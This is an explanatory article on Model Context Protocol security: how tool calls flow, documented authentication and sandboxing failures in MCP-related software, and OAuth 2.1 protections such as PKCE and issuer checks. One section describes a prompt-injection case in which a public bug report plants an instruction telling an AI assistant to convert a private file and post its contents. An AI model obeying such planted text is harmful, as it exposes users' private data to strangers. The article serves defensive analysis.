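# Sandboxing and Built-in Authentication as Defaults in Tool Protocols for AI Agents

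## What is a tool protocol, and what would a safe default change?

A tool protocol is a common set of message formats that lets a language model use outside software, such as a file reader, a database or someone's online account. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before MCP, developers often had to write a custom connector for each pairing of AI model and data source. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP's security, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) call this the "M × N integration problem". Connecting ten models to fifty data sources can take up to 500 custom connectors, but with a common protocol each of the sixty models and data sources implements the same interface once.

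In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. The stated purpose was vendor-neutral governance (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). The current revision of the specification dates from 28 July 2026. In the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits, but downloads include automated builds, so they are a poor guide to the number of users. The directory of servers for Anthropic's Claude assistant is a better guide to scale. It has over 950 entries, which millions of people use every day, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

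Much of the argument over MCP's security concerns standardised authentication, which determines who may call a tool, and sandboxing, which limits what a running tool can access. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* currently makes authorization optional, and the security guidance in Model Context Protocol (2025) only recommends sandboxing. Advocates of safe defaults want both safeguards to apply unless someone deliberately switches them off.

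### How a tool call travels

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the AI application that the user sees, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. A server is a program that offers tools, and a client is a connector inside the host. The host creates one client for each server, enforces the security boundaries and does not share the full conversation with the servers. A server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to see into other servers.

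Servers can be local or remote. The host starts a local server as a process on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (stdio), the text channels that every process has. A remote server runs on the provider's infrastructure and, according to Google Cloud's *MCP server overview*, offers an HTTP endpoint, a web address to which AI applications send requests.

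For example, a software developer might have an assistant on her laptop that is connected to two servers. The remote one belongs to an issue tracker, where her team records bugs and requests, and it acts through her account. The local one converts files between formats. She installed it from a public package registry with a single command and has never read its code. She asks the assistant to turn a design document on her disk into a PDF, and to comment on an open issue when the PDF is ready.

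Before the assistant can do either, each client sends its server a `tools/list` request. The reply gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of `get_weather`, whose schema has one required argument, a piece of text called `location`. The converter's reply would look much the same, except that its tool would take a file path and a target format. The host puts these descriptions into the model's input, next to the developer's request.

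The model then picks a tool and fills in the arguments, producing only text. The host reads that text, and the client turns it into a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. The first effect outside the model comes when the server runs the tool and, for example, opens a file or posts a comment on the issue. The client passes the result back to the host, which adds it to the conversation, and the model answers the user or makes another call. Many error messages return the same way, so a model that supplied a date in the wrong format can correct it and try again.

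Since its July 2026 revision, the Model Context Protocol has had no opening handshake or session. Instead, every request carries the protocol version and the client's name and supported features. In the announcement's sample call, the client is "my-app", version 1.0. Any program can send the same name and version, so proof of identity has to come from a separate credential.

The model never contacts a server directly, so the host can check each call before sending it. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call and that the application show the user the call's arguments before sending them. Gaire and colleagues describe this human check as the primary defence against the risks of AI agents, and often the only one.

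### Who writes the arguments?

In most software, a programmer decides before release which function runs and where its arguments come from, so colleagues can review and test that choice. MCP's tools are "model-controlled", in the specification's term, meaning that the model selects them during the conversation based on whatever text is in its input.

Some of that text comes from people other than the user. Suppose the issue tracker is public, and a stranger files a bug report containing an instruction for AI assistants to convert a certain private file and post its contents as a comment. When the developer asks for a summary of new issues, the client fetches the report and the host adds it to the conversation. The stranger's instruction and the developer's request are now text in the same input, and the model may fail to tell them apart. If it follows the stranger's instruction, its next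 call to the converter will contain a file path the stranger chose, even though the call is valid and comes from the developer's own assistant.

This is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly follows text in data or tool descriptions as an instruction. Gaire and colleagues list documents, emails and the outputs of other tools among its carriers. Tool descriptions can carry it too, because the host feeds them to the model before any tool is called. The attack needs no flaw in either server, since the converter converts a file and the tracker posts a comment, as designed.

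Gaire and colleagues point out that a model can also invent a tool's parameters without any attacker involved, and that this mistake can send sensitive data to a public log just as an attack can. Limiting what the tool can reach helps in both cases, because the limit does not depend on why the parameters are bad.

### Identity, permission and confinement

Two terms from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, help distinguish the remedies. The tutorial defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting that party access. The issue tracker authenticates a request when it establishes that the developer's assistant sent it on her behalf. It authorizes the request when it lets the assistant add a comment, and it may still block the assistant from deleting the project.

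MCP's specification uses "authorization" to cover both authentication and authorization. It builds on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard that lets a user allow an application to act on their account without giving it their password. Because authorization in this broad sense is optional, a server can conform to MCP without requiring any login, not just without separating permission to read from permission to write.

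Sandboxing restricts the program that runs the tool, whoever called it. A sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, network addresses and system functions that a process can use. Saltzer and Schroeder's nearest term is confinement, which means allowing a "borrowed program" to have access to data but preventing it from releasing the information. The converter is a borrowed program in this sense. Red Hat's *MCP security logging and runtime security measures* describes a similar case, an image-resizing tool in a container (an isolated environment for a process) with one dedicated directory and no network access. A faulty tool could still ruin the images in that directory, but it could not read the developer's saved passwords or send anything over the network.

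Enforcement matters because someone who writes a malicious converter will label it harmless. A server can attach annotations to its tools, for instance to mark one as read-only, but the Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The operating system applies a sandbox from outside the tool, so the sandbox's restrictions hold regardless of the label.

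For the converter, the main concern is confinement. According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, a local server runs with the same privileges as the client that starts it, so without further limits it can open nearly any file that the developer can. There is little doubt about who is calling it, since over stdio the process talks only to the client that launched it. A login would achieve very little, because the developer would be proving her identity to a program on her own laptop, and the program would still have access to her files.

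The worry with the issue tracker is identity. Its server cannot browse her disk and receives only what the client sends. But it is on the open internet, where anyone can send it requests, and it holds many customers' data, so it has to identify the person on whose behalf each request is made.

This division has exceptions. Some local servers listen over HTTP, where other processes on the machine may reach them, and the same guidance recommends restricting access to these with a token or some other means. A local server may also hold a key to an online service, which under MCP it should read from its environment, the settings the host passes to the process when it starts. And the issue tracker's operator has good reason to confine its own server, because a flaw in it could expose one customer's data to another. Still, someone who has time for only one safeguard on each server should confine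 the converter and require a login for the tracker.

The stranger's bug report shows why neither safeguard can replace the other. The tracker's identity check passes because the request comes from the developer's assistant. But a sandbox around the converter stops the theft, as long as the private file is outside the folder the converter may read.

### Fail-safe defaults and least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight principles for designing protection systems. Under one of them, fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless explicitly stated conditions are met. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and people inside may use only in an emergency. Saltzer and Schroeder favored this default because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer starts from no access and forgets a needed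 permission, a legitimate user is refused and complains. If the designer starts from open access and forgets a prohibition, everything still works, and the gap can last until somebody exploits it.

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs. The converter needs to read the documents it converts and write the results, but it does not need network access. The assistant's credential for the issue tracker needs to allow reading and commenting in the projects the developer works on, and probably nothing else.

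It is easy to follow one principle and break the other, because fail-safe defaults cover the case where nobody has made a decision, while least privilege covers how much access to grant once somebody has. A tracker that rejects every anonymous request but asks for full control of the account at login has a fail-safe default but violates least privilege. The same is true of a sandbox that starts closed and offers only an "allow everything" button.

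In the debate over MCP, a safe default is a protective setting that applies unless someone deliberately changes it. Today, a developer who wants to confine the converter may have to find a container tool, work out which folders the converter needs and write the configuration herself. With a safe default, the converter would start with an empty folder and no network access, so the person who had to act would be whoever wanted to give it more access.

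One objection to safe defaults comes from another of the eight principles on the 1975 list, psychological acceptability, which requires protection to be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. If the converter fails every morning until the developer has clicked through half a dozen permission requests, she will soon stop reading them. A default that causes this approval fatigue may protect her less than its designers expect.

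### Three meanings of "default"

People who want sandboxing or authentication "by default" can mean different things. One meaning is that the protocol should require them. Technical specifications mark the force of each rule with a capitalised word: MUST for an obligation, SHOULD for a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, and MAY for an option. In this sense, a safe default is a rule marked MUST in the MCP specification.

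Or they may want the product to ship with the safeguard switched on. The company that makes the developer's assistant could start every local server in a sandbox whether or not MCP required it, and a user who never opened the settings would be protected.

A weaker demand is that someone recommend the safeguard to the operator, the person or organisation that runs the software. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) urged organisations to go beyond the protocol's own suggestions, and named sandboxing and containers among the standard ways to do so. Such advice works when someone reads it and has time to act on it. A recommended safeguard is a default only in a loose sense, because an operator who does nothing goes without it.

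Someone has to enforce a protocol's requirements, and this is easier for authentication than for sandboxing. A remote server can refuse any request that lacks a credential. It can't check sandboxing the same way, because a `tools/call` request to the converter looks the same whether the converter runs in a locked container or can access the whole disk. MCP could require hosts to sandbox local servers, but compliance would depend on the companies that build the hosts and whoever tests their products. The NSA quotes MCP's own documentation on the general problem: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." Its analysts concluded that secure-by-default behaviour requires careful implementation, good validation tools and a clearer specification.

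The choice of meaning affects how well the developer with the converter is protected. A recommendation helps her only if she has come across it. A product default protects her while she uses the same assistant, but may no longer apply once she copies her list of servers into a different one. A protocol requirement should protect her in every assistant whose maker complies with it.

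## What has gone wrong where tools ran open or unconfined?

Five well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve software built around MCP. MCP Inspector, Langflow and LiteLLM let outsiders in because authentication was missing, weak or broken. The danger in mcp-remote came from a server the user had chosen to connect to, and in postmark-mcp from a package the user had chosen to install. These cases can't show how often such failures happen, because hardly anyone writes about servers where authentication worked. But they include enough detail about what went wrong to examine whether a different default would have helped.

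Researchers who find a flaw usually demonstrate that an attack would work, and the flaw then gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public register of software vulnerabilities. A flaw can get a CVE number even if nobody has used it to attack a real system. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a separate Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, which lists a flaw only when there is evidence that attackers have used it.

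### MCP Inspector: no login on a developer's machine

Developers use MCP Inspector to test a server before connecting it to an assistant. Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* describes its two parts: a browser page where the developer tries out the server's tools, and a proxy that connects the page to the server. The proxy has to start a local server before the developer can test it, so the proxy runs commands it receives from the page.

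Before version 0.14.1, the Inspector's proxy never checked where a command came from. NVD's *CVE-2025-49596 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, attributes it to "lack of authentication between the Inspector client and proxy". A stranger can't normally connect to a program on someone else's laptop, but the laptop's browser can. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25442 · Unknown · Mcp Inspector* (2025) describes an attack that combines a known browser weakness with a forged request. If a developer opened a hostile web page while the Inspector was running, the page could make the browser send the proxy a command that the proxy would run.

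GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) credits the discovery to Rémy Marot of the security company Tenable, while Zealynx's *CVE-2025-49596* names Oligo Security. The fix, published in June 2025, added authentication to the proxy. The flaw was demonstrated rather than observed in an attack, and it put developers at risk if they browsed the web with an old version running.

This is the clearest example of harm that a safe default would have prevented. The Inspector's proxy had no login check, and adding one solved the problem. The usual reason for leaving a login off a local program did not apply, because the proxy accepted network requests and any web page could try to send it one. A sandbox around the processes that the proxy started would have been a useful second barrier, since the attacker's command would have run inside it.

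### Langflow: every visitor an administrator

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents and workflows, which it can offer to other AI applications as tools through MCP. Until October 2026, its auto-login setting was on by default and signed in every visitor, without a password, as a superuser with full control of the installation. A note beside the setting in Langflow's code warned that it "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments", according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026).

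Langflow's default auto-login saves a step for someone trying it out alone, but many people put Langflow on servers that others could reach. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported that outsiders could exploit about 7,000 publicly accessible installations in June 2026 because of this default.

IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, described the consequences in two bulletins on 2 July 2026. According to IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026), anyone who could reach the server over the network could request and receive a superuser token valid for 365 days. Langflow also had loose rules about which websites could talk to it, so a hostile web page might steal a token through a user's browser, much as with the Inspector. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) reports that an outsider with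 a token could run a program on the server by submitting it to Langflow's Python error checker, which executed parts of the code it checked.

CISA added this combination, CVE-2026-9198, to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog in August, so it counts as an observed attack. By the end of October the catalog held six Langflow flaws. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) notes that attackers had used an older one, also caused by missing authentication, in ransomware campaigns.

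The July fix, version 1.10.1, left auto-login on by default. In August, IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* disclosed a flaw in Langflow's protection of its MCP connections. Each project's authentication setting defaulted to "none", but the code omitted "none" from the list of values that required a key. When the MCP Composer component was enabled, Langflow treated anonymous callers as the superuser. IBM described this as an incomplete fix of an earlier problem.

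Two more critical flaws followed on 28 October, affecting every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. CVE-2026-93680 let an outsider bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 let an outsider run code through Langflow's list of MCP tools. According to Trent, earlier fixes had shortened the life of the superuser token, but Langflow still gave a superuser session to anyone who asked for one. An outsider could use that session to reach the MCP tools for writing workflows, put Python code into a workflow and have the server execute it.

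Version 1.13.0 fixed both flaws and turned auto-login off by default. As of early November, neither flaw was in CISA's catalog, and nobody had publicly confirmed an attack. Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing and attacking systems, already had a module for the login bypass, but the module only listed a server's tools without running anything.

How strongly the October flaws support the case for safe defaults depends on whether servers with auto-login off were also vulnerable. The Metasploit module's test used a server with auto-login on, and The Hacker News points out that IBM did not address the question in its bulletin. If servers with auto-login off were safe, the default was most of the problem; otherwise, some of the fault lay in code that would have failed under any setting.

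Changing an unsafe default late is also worse than starting with a safe one. Langflow 1.10.1 and earlier created a superuser account with a publicly known name and password, according to *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability*. Langflow was supposed to remove that account when an operator turned auto-login off, but the removal failed if someone had already signed in through auto-login. An operator who followed the warning could still have a server that accepted the published password. Operators upgrading to 1.13.0 had to prepare an account for password sign-in beforehand or risk locking themselves out.

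### LiteLLM: a login that accepted any token

LiteLLM is a gateway that an organisation uses to send requests to AI models from many companies. It holds the keys to the organisation's accounts with those companies and can connect to tools through MCP. Shriki (2026) reports in *Off Guard*, a study from the cloud-security company Wiz, that about a third of cloud environments contain LiteLLM.

Unlike the Inspector's proxy, LiteLLM's MCP endpoint required a credential. It was meant to accept either LiteLLM's own key or an OAuth token for an outside service such as GitHub, which LiteLLM would pass to that service to check. If a credential failed the check for a LiteLLM key, the code treated it as a possible OAuth token and let the request proceed with an empty identity, even if the credential was made-up text.

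The outsider could then use any MCP server that the operator had marked as available to every user, because the empty identity counted as a user. LiteLLM's documentation recommends this setting for low-risk tools such as calendars, but if an operator had applied it to a database tool, an outsider could run queries on it. Shriki confirmed that the bypass worked on hundreds of gateways on the public internet.

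This flaw, CVE-2026-59822, was a coding error, so careful operators with strong keys were as exposed as careless ones. Version 1.84.0 corrected it. An assessment dated 9 July 2026 in the MITRE (2026) record found no exploitation. By 2 September, CISA had added the flaw to its catalog, according to the security vendor Corgea, and Wiz had seen attackers use it against honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to watch for attacks. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists credential theft and cryptocurrency mining among the attacks that Wiz recorded on decoy LiteLLM and MCP servers. Decoys provide good evidence of attempted attacks, but they don't show how many real organisations lost anything.

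CISA had already added another MCP-related LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, to the catalog in June (The Hacker News, 2026). It affected a feature for previewing an MCP server before saving it. The feature accepted a full description of a local server, including the command that starts it, so anyone with a valid LiteLLM login could run commands on the gateway's machine. Stricter login checks would not have stopped these users, but starting each previewed server in a sandbox would have limited what the command could reach.

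Besides these coding errors, LiteLLM had insecure defaults. Shriki's team scanned 3,074 gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6% either accepted the default administrator key, "sk-1234", or required no login. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) attributes all 294 of these to the key, but Wiz's own figure includes gateways that required no login. If an operator had set up no authentication, LiteLLM gave every visitor administrator powers. An administrator could add a "guardrail", Python code meant to filter requests, which the server would run as root, the account with unrestricted access to the machine.

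LiteLLM's developers have since fixed the guardrail flaw and the automatic administrator access. A gateway with the example key is harder to classify, because it has a login and would pass a simple check for one. A safe default would have to do more than require a key. LiteLLM could, for instance, generate a random key at installation or refuse to start with the example key.

### mcp-remote: a flaw in the login code itself

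Some AI applications can start local servers but cannot log in to remote ones. A small program called mcp-remote handles the login for them. The application starts mcp-remote as if it were a local server, and mcp-remote forwards messages to the remote server. To begin a login, the remote server supplies the address of a web page, which mcp-remote opens in the user's browser.

Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 of mcp-remote passed an address from the server to the operating system without checking that it was only an address, so a malicious server could send text that the user's machine would run as a command. The software-security company JFrog disclosed the flaw, CVE-2025-6514, in July 2025, when the package had more than 437,000 downloads. The disclosure was based on a working attack, not on known victims. JFrog demonstrated the flaw most fully on Windows, where the attacker could choose the whole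 command. Version 0.1.16 fixed it.

Requiring authentication would not have helped here, because the malicious server was the other party to the login and the faulty code existed to support logging in. Wider use of standardised authentication could even have exposed more people to this bug. That is a reason to test login code thoroughly and to have a second barrier behind it.

A sandbox could have kept the attacker's command away from the user's documents and saved passwords. But mcp-remote needs to open a browser, and a sandbox that let it start any program to do so would also have let the attack through. It is safer for the host to open the page on mcp-remote's behalf, after checking that it has received an ordinary web address.

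### postmark-mcp: a package that turned malicious

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a package in the public npm registry, was secretly copying emails to an outside address. The package let an assistant send email through Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software, but Postmark had not published it. Fifteen versions had worked as advertised before version 1.0.16 added a line of code that blind-copied each email to the outside address.

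This attack affected real users. Koi put the package's downloads at about 1,500 a week, but the number of people affected and emails copied is uncertain. The publisher removed the package from the registry, but this did not remove the copies people had already installed. Those users had to delete the package themselves and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

Postmark-mcp is a poor example of why untrusted tools belong in a sandbox, though people draw that lesson from it. The package needed network access to Postmark and the user's Postmark key to do its job, so a sandbox would have had to allow both. The stolen copies of emails went out by the same route with the same key. A sandbox would have protected the rest of the user's disk, but this package didn't touch it.

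Asking the user to approve each email would probably have failed too. The host can show the arguments the model supplies, such as the recipient and the text, but postmark-mcp added the extra recipient after the host had passed on the call. The safeguard that fits this case is pinning, which means installing one exact version and changing it only deliberately. Trent recommends it for MCP packages generally. A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have been safe until they chose to upgrade, and a review of the new version's code might have caught the added line.

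### Can a default make up for a coding error?

Some of these failures came from bad defaults that a better setting would fix, as with MCP Inspector. Others were coding errors that a better setting would not fix, such as LiteLLM's acceptance of invented tokens. Much of the Langflow and LiteLLM evidence involves both, because the default determined who could reach the error.

Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026) records a flaw in Langflow's code checker that "any authenticated user" could exploit. In a company that required passwords, that meant employees and anyone who had stolen an employee's login, but with auto-login on, it meant everyone who could reach the server. Only administrators could exploit LiteLLM's guardrail flaw, except on gateways where anyone could become an administrator. Safe defaults would not have removed either bug, but far fewer people could have exploited them. IBM itself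 blames another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-8057, on "insecure defaults" together with the unchecked execution of code.

Langflow's code said that auto-login was for development, so operators who left it on and put the tool on the internet arguably deserve some of the blame. But few operators would look where that warning appeared, and nothing about a running server would have prompted them to. With auto-login off, an operator who has forgotten to set a password can't sign in and learns of the oversight within a minute, as Saltzer and Schroeder's case for fail-safe defaults predicts.

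Sandboxing by default would have limited what an intruder could do after getting past the login, though how much would depend on what was sandboxed. LiteLLM needs its owner's keys to work, so a sandbox around the whole gateway would protect the rest of the machine but not the keys. A separate sandbox for the submitted guardrail code, with no keys inside it, would protect much more.

The boundary also has to be one that the confined code can't undo. Langflow tried to restrict the Python code that users could run in one of its components by allowing it to import only listed modules, which by default meant only the math module. According to IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection*, Python automatically adds its full set of built-in functions unless a program explicitly withholds them, and Langflow had not withheld them. The code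 could therefore open files and import modules that weren't on the list. If Langflow had run the code in a separate process with no access to those files, the operating system would have stopped the code from opening them even though the list had failed.

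## How does standardised authentication work, and what does each check stop?

For remote servers, MCP's standard login uses OAuth 2.1. The developer logs in on a web page that belongs to the issue tracker or its login provider, and her assistant receives an access token, a credential with limited scope and lifetime that its client sends with each request. An older version of OAuth let users type their passwords into the application. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) now forbids this, partly because it trained people to enter passwords outside the real login page.

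OAuth's designers originally assumed that a programmer would know which services an application would use and would write their addresses into it. An MCP user can add a new server at any time, so the client has to ask that server where to log in, and the server may belong to an attacker. MCP's July 2026 revision tightened six parts of this process. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of the six ideas was new to OAuth, but they matter more when one client deals with many servers and many login services.

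### From refusal to access token

The client's first request to the tracker has no token. The tracker refuses it with status 401, "Unauthorized", and normally includes the address of a metadata file and the scopes (named permissions, such as `issues:read`) the client will need. The metadata file names at least one authorization server, the service that logs users in and issues tokens. If the refusal leaves out the file's address, the client checks standard locations on the tracker's site in the order listed in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026).

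The client then fetches a second file, this time from the authorization server. It gives the address of the login page, the features the server supports, and the server's official identifier, called the issuer. The client must reject the file if the issuer differs at all from the identifier it used to find the file. Otherwise, `attacker.example` could publish a file that lists `honest.example` as its issuer, and later checks that rely on the issuer would be useless.

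Next the client needs an ID, which it can get in three ways (compared below). It then opens the login page in the developer's browser, passing its ID, the scopes it is requesting and the address the browser should return to. She logs in, sees a consent page that names the assistant, and approves. The authorization server sends her browser back to the assistant with a single-use authorization code. The client sends the code directly to the authorization server and receives an access token. It may also receive a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without another login.

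The code passes through the browser so that the token never has to, because anything in a browser's address bar can leak, for instance through the browsing history. A leaked code is much less dangerous than a leaked token because it works only once and the client has to prove that it began the login.

From then on, the client sends the token in a header of every request. MCP no longer has sessions, so the tracker must check the token every time instead of relying on an earlier check.

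This process has its own risks because the client fetches addresses that an untrusted server supplies. If the client runs in a company's cloud, a malicious server can point it at an internal address that gives out the company's credentials. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients require encrypted connections and block private network addresses. It also forbids clients from opening login pages through a command shell, which would prevent flaws like the one in mcp-remote.

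### PKCE makes a stolen code useless

When an assistant runs on a laptop or phone, the operating system passes it the authorization code, and another program may be able to intercept the code. *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients* (Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal, 2015) describes a malicious app that registers for the same kind of return address as the genuine app, receives the code and exchanges it for a token. Attackers were already doing this by the time the paper was published.

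Their remedy, PKCE (pronounced "pixy"), ensures that only the client that began a login can exchange the code. Before it opens the browser, the client generates a random secret, the verifier, and computes a challenge from it:

challenge = BASE64URL(SHA256(verifier))

SHA256 is a hash function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. BASE64URL writes the result in characters that are safe in a web address. Sakimura and colleagues give a worked pair:

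- verifier: `dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk`
- challenge: `E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM`

The client sends the challenge through the browser at the start of the login, and the authorization server stores it with the code. The client keeps the verifier secret until the exchange, then sends it with the code over an encrypted connection. The authorization server hashes the verifier and issues a token only if the result equals the stored challenge. A thief who has seen both the code and the challenge would still have to guess the verifier, which should contain 256 bits of randomness.

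PKCE also has a "plain" mode, in which the challenge is the verifier itself, so anyone who can read the first request can defeat it. MCP clients must use the hashed mode whenever they technically can. They must also refuse to log in if the authorization server's metadata does not list PKCE support, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). Otherwise, an authorization server without PKCE would ignore the extra values, and the login would appear to work normally without the protection.

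### Exact return addresses and the state value

PKCE doesn't help if the attacker starts the login, because the attacker then knows the verifier. For example, an attacker could send the developer a link to the tracker's real login page. The link would contain her assistant's ID but a return address on the attacker's site. She would see the name of an assistant she uses and might well approve. If she did, the code would go to the attacker.

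Authorization servers prevent this by accepting only return addresses that exactly match one listed for the client. Some used to allow patterns, and attackers exploited the resulting mistakes. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a company registers the pattern `*.somesite.example/*` to allow any of its own subdomains. A careless authorization server lets the asterisk stand for any characters and accepts `attacker.example/.somesite.example`, which is on the attacker's site. The only exception to exact matching is that programs on the user's own machine may use any port number on `localhost`, the name a computer uses for itself.

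The state value stops the reverse attack, in which the attacker tries to get the developer to use the attacker's account. The attacker logs in to the tracker as themselves, keeps the unused code, and gets her browser to deliver it to her assistant. If the assistant accepts the code, it connects to the attacker's account, and the attacker can read any private notes she asks it to post. To prevent this, the client adds a random state value to each login request and discards any reply that doesn't return the same value.

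PKCE stops this attack too, because the attacker's code is tied to a different challenge. This overlap may be why MCP requires PKCE but only recommends the state value. The attacker could try to get around PKCE by deleting the challenge from their own login request, so that their code isn't tied to one. Authorization servers must therefore reject an exchange that includes a verifier if the login began without a challenge.

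### Issuer validation stops mix-ups

Suppose the developer also connects her assistant to a free icon library run by an attacker. The library names the attacker's authorization server, so the client opens the attacker's login page. The page immediately redirects her browser to the tracker's authorization server with a request for access to the tracker. If she approves, that server sends a genuine code to the client. The client still treats the login as one for the icon library, so it sends the code to the attacker.

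This is a mix-up attack, and it gets past all the checks described so far. The code returns to the right address, and the attacker has copied the state value and the challenge from the original request. PKCE fails because the client sends the attacker its verifier along with the code. The developer might notice that the consent page is the tracker's, but she is connecting a new tool and expects to approve something.

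*OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification*, by Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, provides the remedy. The authorization server includes its own identifier, in a value called `iss`, when it sends the browser back. The client compares `iss` with the issuer it recorded before opening the browser. In this case, the client recorded the icon library's issuer but received the tracker's, so it must discard the code without sending it to anyone. Even an extra slash at the end counts as a mismatch.

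The `iss` value is not signed. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett explain that it doesn't need to be, because an attacker who could alter the reply could also read the code in it and would not need a mix-up.

The more serious gap is that MCP only recommends that authorization servers send `iss`. A client must reject a reply without `iss` if the authorization server's metadata states that the server sends it. If the metadata doesn't state this, the client accepts the reply, and a mix-up attack can succeed. The Model Context Protocol specification states that a future revision is expected to make `iss` mandatory. Clients that use only one authorization server don't need this check, but an MCP client may use a different one for each MCP server the developer adds.

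### A token for one server only

Access tokens in MCP are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Say the developer's company uses the same authorization server for its issue tracker and its calendar, and an attacker takes over the calendar's MCP server. That server receives her token with every calendar request. If the tracker accepts the same token, the attacker can read and write her issues.

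Audience binding prevents this by making each token valid at one named server. The client names the server in a `resource` value when it opens the login page and again when it exchanges the authorization code for a token. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) describes a user who approves access to her calendar and her contacts in one login. The client first gets a token that works for one hour at the calendar only, then uses its refresh token to get a separate one for the contacts. The paper discourages issuing one token for both, because either service could then use it at the other.

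MCP clients must send the `resource` value even if the authorization server doesn't support it and may ignore it. MCP servers must reject any token that wasn't issued for them, so the protection depends on the tracker's own code checking each token's audience. If the tracker skips that check and accepts every valid token from its authorization server, it will also accept tokens bound to other services.

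Audience binding also doesn't help if a thief copies the tracker's token and uses it at the tracker. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend tying tokens to a cryptographic key, which the client must prove it holds each time it uses the token. MCP's core specification uses ordinary bearer tokens and recommends short lifetimes to limit the damage. More checks may follow, because researchers are still finding new attacks on OAuth. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (Würtele, 2026) collects these attacks.

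### Why servers may not pass tokens through

Many MCP servers rely on another service. The tracker's MCP server, for example, might fetch issues by calling the tracker's older programming interface (API). The easiest way to build this is for the server to accept any token the client sends and forward it to the API, which checks whether it is valid. MCP forbids this, which it calls token passthrough. The server must accept only tokens issued for itself and get a separate token for its own calls to the API.

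One reason is that a server that doesn't check tokens can't tell its callers apart. A thief with a stolen API token could send requests through the server, and the API's logs might show the wrong source, which would make the theft harder to investigate. The token may also go unchecked if the API relies on the MCP server to check it and the MCP server relies on the API. LiteLLM's login bypass arose in a similar setup.

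Forwarding tokens also makes it harder to add protections later. A server that starts as a simple relay may eventually need to limit how often each client can call it, which is easier if clients already have their own tokens.

### What does a client's ID prove?

The consent page asks the developer to approve a particular application, so the authorization server needs to know which application is asking. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) supports three methods:

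| Method | How the client gets its ID | What the ID proves |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | Someone registers the client with the authorization server in advance | The client has an entry in the operator's records; if it also holds a secret, that it is probably the registered client |
| Dynamic client registration (deprecated) | The client submits its details automatically and receives a new ID | Only that someone submitted those details |
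| Client ID metadata document | The client uses the web address of a file that describes it | Whoever controls that web domain published the client's name and return addresses |

A client that supports all three registration methods should use a pre-registered ID if it has one. Otherwise, it should try a metadata document, then dynamic registration. If none of these works, it should ask the user to enter the details by hand.

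Pre-registration gives the authorization server's operator the most control, since a person can review each client before it gets an ID. However, a secret stored in a desktop assistant's files can't prove the client's identity, because every copy contains the same files and anyone who downloads one can extract the secret. Pre-registration also requires the client's maker and the server's operator to arrange it in advance, which isn't practical for an assistant that can connect to any MCP server its users choose.

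Dynamic client registration was the earlier solution to this problem. Any client could quickly register itself, but the authorization server could not confirm the name the client gave, so an attacker's program could register under the name of a popular assistant. IETF's *CIMD* (2026) notes that the method also left operators with growing lists of inactive clients to clean up. MCP deprecated it in July 2026 but still allows it for older authorization servers.

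A client ID metadata document is a small file that the assistant's maker puts on its own website. It contains the assistant's name, its permitted return addresses and its ID, which must be identical to the file's web address. When the authorization server receives this ID, it fetches the file and checks that the requested return address is on the list. An attacker can copy the file to another domain but can't change the original, so trust should rest on the domain. Operators can accept any client this way, or only clients from domains they have approved.

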